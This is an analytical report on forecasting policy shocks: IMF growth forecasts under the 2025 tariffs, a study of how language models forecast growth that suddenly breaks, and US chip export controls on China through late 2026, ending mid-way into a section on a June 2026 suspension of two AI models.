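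American courts ruled against the tariffs but paused their rulings during the appeals (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The tariffs stayed in force until 20 February 2026, when the Supreme Court held that the emergency-powers law behind them did not authorise tariffs. Trump then announced a 10 percent worldwide tariff under another law, according to ASIL, an association of international lawyers. That law allows at most 15 percent for 150 days. Tariff Center's *US Tariff History Timeline* reports that a trade court ruled in May that the replacement tariff was also unlawful, but that the tariff remained in effect during the appeal. A forecaster who correctly predicted the Supreme Court's decision could still have wrongly expected it to end the tariffs.

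The International Monetary Fund (IMF) had to publish its twice-yearly forecast for the world economy while tariffs were changing. It combines separate forecasts for each country, which are consistent only if they all assume the same tariffs. The IMF (2025) therefore replaced its usual baseline with a "reference forecast" based on the policies in place on 4 April. Those policies had changed by the time the forecast came out later that month.

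Fixing the reference forecast at 4 April made it easy to interpret, but it also meant treating tariffs announced two days earlier as if they would last. The IMF's *April 2025 WEO Chapter 1 Presentation* (2025) also gave two alternative forecasts. The one without the 2 April tariffs put world growth at 3.2 percent in both 2025 and 2026. The one that included changes made after 4 April was close to the reference forecast, because higher tariffs on China offset the relief for other countries. The IMF did not attach probabilities to the three forecasts.

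The table shows the IMF's figures for world growth, in percent, in successive editions.

| Edition | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| April 2025 (reference forecast) | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| July 2025 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| October 2025 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| January 2026 | 3.3 (estimate of outcome) | 3.3 |
| April 2026 (reference forecast) | – | 3.1 |
| July 2026 | – | 3.0 |

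### Why growth was higher than forecast

The IMF's April forecast of global growth in 2025 was half a percentage point below the January 2026 estimate, while the forecast made before any of the new tariffs matched it. Governments had reversed part of the policy, and the average US tariff rate in the IMF's projections fell from 24.4 percent in April to 17.3 percent in July. *IMF Sees Global Growth Slowing to 3.2% in 2025* (Ferreira, 2025) attributes the whole 0.4-point upgrade to the forecast between April and October to milder tariffs.

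That is probably too much, because the upgrade brought the forecast back to 3.2 percent, the IMF's figure for a world without the 2 April tariffs, while the average tariff rate was still well above its level before that date. If the reversals undid about half of the April increase, they would account for roughly 0.2 points of the error. They cannot account for all of it, because growth in 2025 was slightly higher than even the forecast without those tariffs.

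Some of the strength came from goods shipped early. A firm that fears a tariff postpones building a factory, which it could not easily resell, but buys goods sooner because it can store them. American importers stockpiled Chinese goods before the annual renewal decisions of the 1990s, and buyers of AI chips have done the same before export controls. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025) describes early shipments as a temporary support that was already fading. Early shipments should have raised growth in the first half of 2025 and lowered it afterwards, so they explain the surprise early in the year better than the forecast error for the whole year. In January 2026 the IMF raised its forecast for 2026, which does not suggest that it expected early shipments to reduce growth much that year.

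The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026), published that month, gives most weight to other causes. It says that investment in technology, government spending, low interest rates and other easy financial conditions, and the adaptability of companies had offset the changes in trade policy. It does not estimate how much of the error each cause explains. The first three would have helped growth with or without tariffs. But if companies adapted by finding new suppliers and customers more easily than expected, the IMF had overestimated the damage from the tariffs themselves.

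These explanations have different implications for later years. If spending on AI hid the damage, growth will suffer when that spending slows. If companies made few changes because they expected the tariffs to end, the damage will grow as the tariffs stay in place, as it did after 2020 and after the Brexit vote. If companies simply adapted, there may be little damage left to come. One year of world growth is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Handley and Limão could isolate the effect of the tariff threat only because the threat varied across thousands of products.

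Growth in 2026 will be even harder to interpret. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) cut the forecast in April because of a war in the Middle East. According to the Australian Industry Group (2026), the IMF's July forecast was 3.0 percent, with demand for AI offsetting part of the war's effect. If growth is 3.0 percent, the IMF's April 2025 forecast for 2026 will have been exactly right, but largely because of a war that the IMF did not foresee.

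### Forecasting the start and the duration

The IMF's April 2026 edition was again a reference forecast, but this time the IMF explicitly assumed how long the disruption from the war would last. It expected the disruption to fade by the middle of the year, in line with commodity futures prices, and added scenarios in which the war lasted longer or spread. The same approach would have suited the tariffs of 2025. Someone who gave the tariffs even odds of lasting or being cancelled at once would have forecast growth of 0.5 × 2.8 + 0.5 × 3.2, or 3.0 percent, which would still have been too low, but by 0.3 points instead of 0.5.

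When a government can reverse a policy quickly, a forecast needs to estimate both how likely the policy is to start and how quickly it tends to end. If a restriction has a 2 percent chance of starting in any month when it is not in force, the chance that it starts at least once in two years is 38 percent. That figure does not account for how long the restriction would last.

| Chance of ending each month | Average duration | Expected months in force over two years | Chance it is in force at the end |
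|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 months | 1.9 | 9% |
| 5% | 20 months | 3.7 | 24% |

A question such as "Will the government restrict exports before 2029?" would get the same answer in both rows, but a chip company deciding whether to build a factory needs the information in the last two columns.

Forecasters should also update their estimate of how long a policy will last as it ages. Suppose a forecaster thinks a new restriction is equally likely to be a bargaining move, with a 30 percent chance of ending each month, or a settled policy, with a 3 percent chance. At first, the chance that it ends in the next month is 16.5 percent. If it is still in force after six months, the forecaster should be 88 percent sure that it is a settled policy, and the monthly chance of its ending falls to about 6 percent. Firms may have reasoned similarly after 2020, when the tariffs on China stayed in force after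 the president who had introduced them left office.

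## An experiment on growth that suddenly breaks

In May 2026, Merrill, Lee and Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute tested how well language models forecast accelerating growth that may suddenly break, as the growth of AI time horizons could under a new rule. They reported in *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) that more capable models made worse forecasts at long forecast horizons. In November, a study of newer models by much the same team found the opposite, though it used different questions.

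The May study covered 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and ranked them by capability on an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. For each question, a model gave five percentiles of its forecast, from the 10th to the 90th. The main score was the CRPS, which measures the accuracy of the whole forecast distribution. The results are rank correlations between capability and accuracy, where +1 means the models rank in the same order on both and −1 means the order is reversed.

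### A strategy game and artificial epidemics

The first test used Freeciv, an open-source game in which civilisations found cities, develop technologies and fight wars. Computer players ran the games. The language models read a report on the first 60 turns and forecast, for example, how much money a civilisation would have 30 to 210 turns later. The correlation was +0.67 at 30 turns and −0.42 at 210.

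The reversal came from quantities that can collapse. At 210 turns, the correlation was negative for money, territory, population and the number of cities. It was positive for the number of technologies, which cannot fall, and for a civilisation's overall score. Money had the strongest effect and was the only quantity whose correlation was statistically significant on its own. In 91 percent of the games, money fell by more than 40 percent from its peak. For territory, population and the number of cities together, the correlation was −0.26, which could be chance.

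Many of the models were closely related, so the experiment had fewer independent tests than models. But when Merrill and colleagues kept only the most capable model from each of 16 release families, the correlation at 210 turns strengthened to −0.68.

A strategy game is complex, so the researchers also generated 50 artificial epidemics with a standard disease model. Each day, infected people pass the disease on at a set rate, and a fixed share of them recover. Cases grow exponentially while nearly everyone is still susceptible. Some time between day 70 and day 149, a public-health measure cuts transmission by 30 to 70 percent, and cases eventually decline. The language models received 60 days of unlabelled numbers, all from before the measure, and forecast up to 210 days ahead. The correlation was −0.62.

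In a control with linear growth and a similar sudden drop, the correlation was +0.61. It was +0.70 when the drop was permanent. A break alone therefore does not put the stronger models at a disadvantage.

### Real epidemics, house prices and hyperinflation

The next table gives the main results, including those for real data. In all of these tests except the game, the models received only numbers, with no indication of what the numbers measured.

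| Series | Forecast horizon | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy game | 210 turns | −0.42 | −0.72 to −0.02 |
| Artificial epidemics | up to 210 days | −0.62 | −0.83 to −0.26 |
| Linear control | up to 210 days | +0.61 | +0.30 to +0.82 |
| COVID-19 in 60 countries | up to 210 days | −0.54 | −0.78 to −0.19 |
| House prices in 19 US cities, from the end of 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 | −0.82 to −0.40 |
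| 12 episodes of hyperinflation | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 | −0.82 to −0.25 |
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962 | 20 weeks | −0.41 | −0.69 to −0.03 |

The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because they knew the growth had broken. The measles data are a better test because they include all 1,339 usable combinations of state and season before the vaccine, both mild and severe. There the correlation fell from +0.64 at two weeks to −0.41 at 20. But each series still had to reach a minimum number of cases, and the researchers used the completed season to pick a starting point before the peak, which a forecaster working at the time could not have done.

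Influenza did not show the reversal. In modern American data the correlation was +0.14, which is indistinguishable from zero. Merrill and colleagues attribute this to flu's gentler growth.

Models from different companies differ in many ways besides capability. The researchers therefore compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, each before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Each version forecast 100 artificial epidemics by continuing strings of numbers. At 210 days, assistant training had made the error at least ten times larger in 41 percent of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63 percent for the larger one, but it never had an effect that large when growth was linear. The larger model also made larger errors on the epidemics, with or without assistant training.

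### How a yes-or-no score can miss the problem

The stronger models detected exponential growth and raised their upper estimates to follow it, but barely changed their lower estimates. When the growth broke, the upper estimates were far above the result.

Suppose a disease now causes 100 cases a week, and two models forecast the weekly number ten weeks ahead:

| | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
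| Chance of 80 cases | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of 200 cases | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of 1,600 cases | 0% | 30% |
| Brier score for "more than 100 cases", if the result is 150 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| CRPS if the result is 150 | 30 | 161 |
| CRPS if the result is 1,600 | 1,430 | 691 |

Lower scores are better. Both models have a 10th percentile of 80, but the bold model's 90th percentile is 1,600 and the cautious model's is 200. If growth breaks and the result is 150 cases, the bold model has the better Brier score on whether there would be more than 100, because it gave that an 80 percent chance. Its CRPS is five times worse, mainly because it gave a 30 percent chance to 1,600, which adds 0.3² × 1,400 = 126. If its top value were 16,000 instead, its Brier score would still be 0.04, but its CRPS would be 1,457.

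Merrill and colleagues found the same conflict when they scored one set of game forecasts both ways. For the quantities that can collapse, the correlation was −0.51 with the CRPS and +0.50 when they converted the forecasts into yes-or-no answers. They recommend using either a score like the CRPS or Brier scores at several high thresholds. Brier scores at high thresholds may not be enough. On the measles data at 16 weeks, they tried nine thresholds, up to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes, and the stronger models did better at every one, because the errors that worsened their CRPS were above the highest threshold.

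The last row of the example shows why high estimates aren't necessarily a mistake. If growth continues to 1,600, the bold model's CRPS is less than half the cautious one's. If 150 and 1,600 are the only possible results, the bold forecast has the better expected CRPS whenever the chance of continued growth is above 15 percent. Data chosen because growth broke cannot show whether a forecaster gave too much weight to continued growth. The researchers also did not test exponential growth that never breaks, so the study measures how much high estimates worsen scores after a break, but not how much they improve scores when growth continues.

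The upper estimates were usually too low. A good 90th percentile should be above 90 percent of outcomes, but the models' 90th percentiles were above only 61 percent of outcomes for the game quantities that can collapse, and 21 percent for measles at 16 weeks. Stronger models came closer to 90 on both. Merrill and colleagues argue that the stronger models lost accuracy on routine cases, where outcomes stayed low. That is hard to reconcile with the measles figures, since most outcomes were above the average model's 90th percentile. A few very large overestimates more likely caused the loss. Several models had average measles errors of more than 100,000 cases, compared with about 400 for three Mistral models.

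The choice of units therefore matters. If we score the example in doublings, the bold model's CRPS after a break is 0.57 and the cautious model's is 0.33. The bold model is still worse, but its score is about 1.7 times the cautious model's, compared with more than 5 times for the earlier scores of 161 and 30. AI time horizons are often better scored in doublings, and forecasts scored that way would be less exposed to this problem than forecasts scored in hours.

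The lower estimates caused errors too. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), a June paper on the strategy game, reports that at the longest horizons about half of the results for money fell below the forecast 10th percentile, when only one in ten should have. A forecaster who expects growth to continue but knows it may break needs a wide range in both directions.

### What naming the subject repaired

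Information about what the numbers measured might have helped the models predict that the growth would end. The researchers first added only a general caution that the trend might or might not continue. The caution did not help with COVID-19 and made little difference for hyperinflation, but it weakened the effect for house prices.

Naming the subject worked better in some cases. For COVID-19, giving the country and start date changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. (The −0.49 differs from the figure in the table because it covers slightly fewer models.) For house prices, naming the city and the index raised the correlation by 0.86, enough to make it positive. The improvement was smaller for measles and for the artificial epidemics. For measles, adding only that the series described a communicable disease moved the correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08.

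For hyperinflation, naming the subject made no difference, although the models could identify the crises. When the researchers asked four models what had been happening in each country at the time, 46 of the 48 answers were correct. In a forecast for Brazil from 1985 to 1989, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform could stabilise prices. It then wrote "But following the trend" and gave a median about seven million times higher than the eventual result.

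The model's reasoning included the policy change, but its numerical forecast gave the change almost no weight. An analyst can make the same mistake by mentioning a possible AI treaty in the text and then publishing a forecast that assumes there will be none. Using the mixture identity helps prevent this, because the analyst has to assign the treaty a probability.

The improvement in the COVID-19 forecasts may also overstate how much context helps, because the models may have memorized what happened in the named country after the named date. Their training data can't include the outcome of a future AI policy.

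### Newer models and human forecasters

Most of the May tests kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, but the available evidence suggests that more reasoning would not have helped them notice that growth could not continue. In the game, 11 models reasoned normally, and the correlation among them was −0.56, stronger than for the whole group. The researchers also reran three leading models on 300 measles series with extended reasoning, and the correlation at long horizons changed by less than 0.03.

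The newest models in the study were older than those now in use. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), a November paper with nearly the same title as the June one, tested 24 models, including Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers replayed each strategy game 1,000 times from the same point so they could compare a forecast with the range of possible results. On questions with numerical answers, the correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.59 and was positive at every horizon.

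The November paper's different result is not a failed replication of the May study, because its numerical questions left out money, the quantity with the strongest effect in May. Four fifths of those questions were about counts that can only rise, such as technologies known or cities captured, and stronger models had also done better on technologies in May. The November paper's longest horizon was shorter, at 150 turns, but that alone does not explain the difference, because the May correlation was already −0.36 at 150 turns. Lee and colleagues do not cite the May study. It is still unclear whether newer models handle collapses better.

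In the November study, a very simple method also beat every model on the numerical questions. It added the average changes from the other games to the current value. Its error was 0.070 on the study's scale, compared with 0.402 for the best model. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the models had not seen the other games, but it shows that a record of similar cases can be valuable.

Another of its tests is closer to forecasting under a known policy. The models received a description of an epidemic and one sentence saying that a given share of the population would be vaccinated on day 21. More capable models forecast the number of infections better, with a correlation of +0.67 between capability and performance. All 23 models compared beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. Models may be more useful for estimating the effects of a stated policy than for judging whether growth will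 break at some unknown time, but the tests used different models and information, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The evidence on people is much thinner. In their June paper, Lee and colleagues describe a trial in which ten people answered 24 questions about two strategy games. Their average forecast scored about as well as one that gave every range of answers the same probability. The trial was too small to compare people with models. Experts have made both kinds of error. Cotra underestimated the growth of AI time horizons, and economists missed nearly all recessions a year ahead.

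### Which AI trends could break this way

The study did not include any measure of AI progress, and only some measures of AI can collapse. If a government stopped all new training runs, the best existing models would keep their abilities, so the record time horizon would level off, much as the number of technologies does in the game. A forecast of continued growth would still be too high, by more each month, but the record would not fall back towards zero.

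Chip shipments to one country, or the number of people with access to a particular model, can fall to zero in a day, so they are more like the money in the game. A forecaster who uses a language model to predict such quantities should ask it for the full range of outcomes, because a good record on yes-or-no questions does not show that the model's upper estimates are sensible.

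## US chip export controls on China, 2022 to 2026

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Legal shipments stopped immediately, and three months later the government let them resume. Few AI policies have changed direction as often as the chip controls, so they are one of the best records for estimating how long an AI policy regime lasts. They also show how long a restriction on inputs such as chips can take to affect AI models.

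### Six changes in four years

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, barred exports to China of Nvidia's best chips, the A100 and H100. The limits covered only chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia released the A800 and H800, which had slower connections. A year later BIS rewrote the limits to cover those chips too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H100's processing power.

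Soon after H20 sales resumed in July 2025, the US government demanded a 15 percent fee on them, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which matches the H100's processing power and has more memory. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips had to pass through the US so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff.

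| Start of regime | Main change | Months it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bars the A100 and H100 | 12 |
| October 2023 | Bars the A800 and H800 as well | 18 |
| April 2025 | Stops the H20 | 3 |
| July 2025 | Lets H20 sales resume | 5 |
| December 2025 | Lets approved buyers have the H200 | 11 |
| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese use of chips in other countries | under 1 so far |

Four of the six changes tightened the controls and two loosened them. Five regimes have ended in 49 months, a hazard rate of about 10 percent a month. At that rate, the chance of at least one more change within a year is 72 percent. With only five endings, the standard error of the hazard rate is about 4.5 percentage points, and moving the rate one standard error either way puts the one-year chance between 49 and 85 percent.

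The table leaves out a December 2024 rule on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, and the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The diffusion rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries, and controlled exports of some model weights, the trained parameters of an AI model. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule. It removed the text only in November 2026, in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirms that the rule was never enforced. A forecaster who counted published rules would have recorded a major tightening that never took effect.

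### China's own limits

The US decision to allow H200 sales led to few sales at first because Beijing held them back. By May 2026 the US had approved ten Chinese buyers, but in July a Commerce Department official told Congress that exports had been "minimal", as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports. That month Beijing considered letting companies buy about 200,000 of the chips, less than half of what they had requested, according to Zafar's *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (2026). In Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026), analysts said the aim was to ease a temporary shortage of training chips while China continued to pursue self-sufficiency.

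The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August, eight months after Trump's decision. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's US allowance still had to stay outside the mainland. By early November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters' sources in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026).

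That stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At roughly $30,000 a chip, that is about 80,000 chips. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stockpile as sold, or one of the figures is wrong. On 17 November Nvidia told investors that its forecast included no further sales of these chips to China.

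Chips can be shipped legally only if both governments agree, so someone who correctly predicted the H200 decision could still have badly overestimated how many chips Chinese companies would receive. If Washington has a 70 percent chance of permitting sales in some quarter, and Beijing has a 30 percent chance of permitting imports when Washington does, the chance of large legal shipments is 21 percent.

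### The position in December 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not import advanced chips could usually rent them abroad. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, filled data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parents a significant amount of computing power. It also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

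Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 chip rates about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used about 2.7 times that much computing power to train its V3 model in 2024. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt, so Chinese internet companies can still legally rent some chips for this purpose.

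The politics behind the rule suggest that it could change again. The official in charge of BIS had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Yet BIS's announcement of the new rule credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted by TechSpot, concluded that the White House had forced the rule on the Commerce Department. Congress is considering further controls. A forecast of the next change therefore has to consider who is winning this argument inside the government, as well as how long past regimes lasted on average.

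### From a rule to a model

Developers can still train new models on installed chips long after an export ban. BIS barred exports of the H800 to China in October 2023. Fourteen months later, in December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, which it had trained on 2,048 H800s in about two months.

Loosening a rule also takes a long time to affect models. The table shows the estimated delay after the H200 decision. The first row uses the actual date of the first deliveries, and the others are rough judgements.

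| Step | Months |
|---|---|
| US permission to first deliveries | 8 |
| Delivery to working data centre | 2–4 |
| Working data centre to trained model | 3–6 |
| Trained model to release | 1–3 |
| Total | 14–21 |

On this estimate, the first models to benefit much from the H200 decision should appear between February and September 2027. Companies that received chips outside the mainland sooner, or that used them to finish a model already in training, could release theirs earlier.

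The full effect of a lasting cut in supply takes longer still. Suppose that Chinese developers' stock of computing power would triple every year without controls, as the world's stock did in 2025, and that a new rule removes half of all new chips. After a year, a stock that started at 100 would reach 200 instead of 300. Without the rule, it would have reached 200 after 7.6 months, so the delay is 4.4 months.

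| Time since the rule | Delay if the rule removes half of new chips | Delay if it removes 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 months | 2.3 months |
| 6 months | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 1 year | 4.4 | 8.3 |
| 2 years | 6.4 | 13.6 |
| Eventually | 7.6 | 17.6 |

The delay levels off because the stock settles at a fixed fraction of what it would have been without the controls. If a share s of new chips still gets through, the eventual delay in years is ln(1/s) / ln(3). Because computing power grows this fast, even a severe shortage causes a delay of months. These figures cover computing power alone. Models may fall behind by less if developers find better algorithms or copy those of the leaders.

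### Ways around the controls

Stockpiling is one of several ways Chinese companies have had to soften the loss of restricted chips. They could stockpile because each rule left some chips legal for a year or more and gave buyers reason to expect another rule. Stockpiling only delays a new rule's effect, because a stockpile bought in 2023 is a small part of what a developer needs in 2026.

Smuggling is harder to measure. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed computers with Nvidia's chips were reaching China illegally (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said Nvidia had complied with the controls. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and that the Justice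 Department was also investigating.

Prices give some idea of how many chips get past the controls. A source told Reuters that by the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the US bars from China, cost more than 20 million yuan. Buyers with enough money could evidently find them, but H200 prices would not have tripled if smuggling had met most of the demand.

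Renting chips abroad may have mattered more than smuggling, because it was often legal and gave developers whole data centres rather than scattered servers. It is also easier for the US to stop, because a data centre in Malaysia needs American suppliers to expand, whereas the US cannot control chips once they have been smuggled into China.

Beijing prefers Chinese-made chips as the substitute. It wants companies to use them for inference (running finished models) and has reserved its limited H200 permits for training. Training is harder to move to Chinese chips because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks without failing, and most training software was written for Nvidia's products. In 2025 DeepSeek tried and failed to train a new model on chips from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer.

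Distillation reduces the number of chips a developer needs, though it still needs some. The developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, as OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing in January 2025. This lets a follower acquire abilities without repeating all the expensive experiments that produced them. It also ties the follower's progress to the leader's, since a model has to be available before anyone can copy its answers. If distillation is important, the gap between the two could stay at a few months whether chip rules are strict or loose. Chip controls cannot prevent distillation, but controls on access to models might.

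### What forecasters expected

Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who had led a US government commission on AI, said in May 2024 that the US was probably two or three years ahead of China. By November he was surprised at how quickly China had caught up, because he had thought the chip restrictions would hold it back. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker that compares models on a common index, estimates that DeepSeek's V3 matched a leading American model 9.8 months after that model's release. Schmidt's estimate was too high by a factor of two or more, at least for the abilities benchmarks measure.

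The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked its participants whether the US would introduce new or expanded controls in 2025 on advanced AI chips, cloud access to AI computing or model weights. Their pooled forecast was 55 percent on 9 May, 56 percent on 31 July and 10 percent in early December. The question was still open with three weeks left in the year, and the government's main decision on chips that December loosened the rules, so the answer was almost certainly no. If so, the May forecast has a Brier score of 0.30, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50 percent, and the December forecast has a score of 0.01.

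The consensus probably fell mainly because there was less time left, rather than because the participants changed their minds. A 56 percent chance over the last five months of the year works out to about 15 percent a month, and a 10 percent chance over the last three weeks works out to about 14 percent a month.

A monthly hazard of 15 percent was also reasonable given the earlier pace of new rules. The US tightened its controls four times in the 30 months after the first rule, counting the memory rule and the diffusion rule, a rate of about 13 percent a month. But 19 months then passed between the H20 stop and the next major tightening in November 2026. With a 15 percent hazard, a gap that long would have only a 5 percent chance, so the hazard had probably fallen, perhaps because the US was negotiating with China over trade. The forecasters may have been wrong to assume that the earlier pace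 would continue through those negotiations.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

Most estimates of the gap between US and Chinese AI compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. This comparison is imperfect because some Chinese models are closed and some American models are open-weight. But Chinese companies have made most of the leading open-weight models since early 2025.

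*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a public closed model first scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind at its release on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day every day after that, so lags at release are easier to compare over time. At release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025 and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

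Epoch AI estimates that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds a gap of 4.4 months using METR's data on time horizons. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model is Chinese and scores where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is probably more accurate for new kinds of work, since developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. None of these estimates include unreleased models that American companies use internally.

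The estimates also disagree about the past. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the widest gap in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3, while *How far behind are open models?* puts the narrowest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Both could be roughly right, because R1 introduced a kind of reasoning that V3 lacked, and a single release can change the measured gap by several months. The measured gap also depends on the choice of benchmarks, since tests that separated the best models in 2023 are too easy for today's. For this reason, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies AI and chips, avoids relying on one fixed set of benchmarks.

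Mozilla estimates that time horizons have doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But if the frontier doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November, they would not catch up. A small difference between two uncertain growth rates is a poor basis for predicting when China will catch up.

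### Why no break appears at the policy dates

None of these measurements shows a clear break after a change in the controls. The October 2023 rule should have begun to affect new models around late 2024, but DeepSeek narrowed the gap at that time. The halt in H20 sales lasted only three months, and the H200 decision is too recent to have had much effect.

This is weak evidence that the controls failed, because the gap is noisy. If a rule removes half of new chips and the resulting delay in computing power carries over fully to models, the delay averages about 2.5 months in the first year. If the measured gap varies between releases with a standard deviation of two months, and four major releases fall on each side of the date, a standard test has only about a 42 percent chance of detecting the change. The real chance is lower, because the effect starts late and on an uncertain date.

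We don't know what the gap between US and Chinese AI would have been without controls. It might have stayed at three or four months, or Chinese companies might have taken the lead. Economists used synthetic controls to study Brexit, but that method requires several similar countries, and no country without chip controls resembles China in AI. A better test would follow Handley and Limão's study of tariff threats and compare Chinese developers that depended heavily on barred chips with those that had data centres abroad, but companies rarely publish the necessary figures.

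The difference in ability can also grow while the gap in months stays constant. When time horizons doubled every seven months, a model three months ahead could complete tasks about 1.3 times as long. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a model with the same lead can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long.

### Did the controls slow China?

The best evidence that the controls left Chinese companies short of computing power comes from the buyers themselves. Companies asked for more than 400,000 H200s, a chip that was no longer Nvidia's best, and paid triple the earlier price on the unofficial market. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of a much weaker Nvidia card that the rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list price. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Beijing's import limits explain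 some of the shortage in 2026, but not the one Liang described two years earlier.

Benchmarks may also miss much of the harm, since they test one copy of a model at a time. A country with a tenth of the computing power can run roughly a tenth as many copies of an equally good model. That limits how many people can use the model and how many AI agents can work on research. Having fewer agents working on research could later widen the gap in models.

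However, after four years of controls, the best Chinese models are only a few months behind the frontier. Access to chips cannot fully explain the remaining gap. Raschka finds that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, even though Amazon can buy any chip it wants. Ergo does not show what the US can do, because the strongest American developers keep their best models closed. The estimates that put Chinese models eight to ten months behind weaken this argument but do not overturn it, since even ten months is much less than many supporters of the controls expected.

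The controls may also have helped Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has long argued that the US was giving away the Chinese market, and James reports that domestic chips now dominate it. Beijing's willingness to leave hundreds of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong suggests it values its own industry more than a quick gain in computing power. However, China was subsidising chipmakers years before 2022, so it would probably have built this industry anyway, if more slowly. The US also restricts the machines and memory that Chinese chipmakers need, which limits how much they can gain from their protected market.

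The evidence that the controls made computing power scarce and expensive in China is much stronger than the evidence that they delayed Chinese models. The controls probably delayed the best Chinese models by some months, but the delay could be close to zero if distillation made up for most of the missing chips. Over five or ten years, the effect could reverse if Chinese chipmakers become competitive sooner than they would have without the controls.

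The November 2026 rule may be a clearer test. Earlier rules mostly reduced the supply of new chips, while this one could take away computing power that Chinese developers already use. If data centres abroad fail to obtain licences by February 2027 and cut off those developers, the effect on models should appear between about June and November 2027. The H200s delivered since August 2026 would begin to help at about the same time, so to separate the two effects, forecasters will need to know which companies lost rented chips and which received new ones.

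## The 18-day suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that evening, and the department withdrew the order 18 days later. The order restricted deployment directly, whereas chip rules take months to affect models. It came two days after a survey asked experts when a government would first restrict the release of an AI model.

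### From a voluntary framework to a licence

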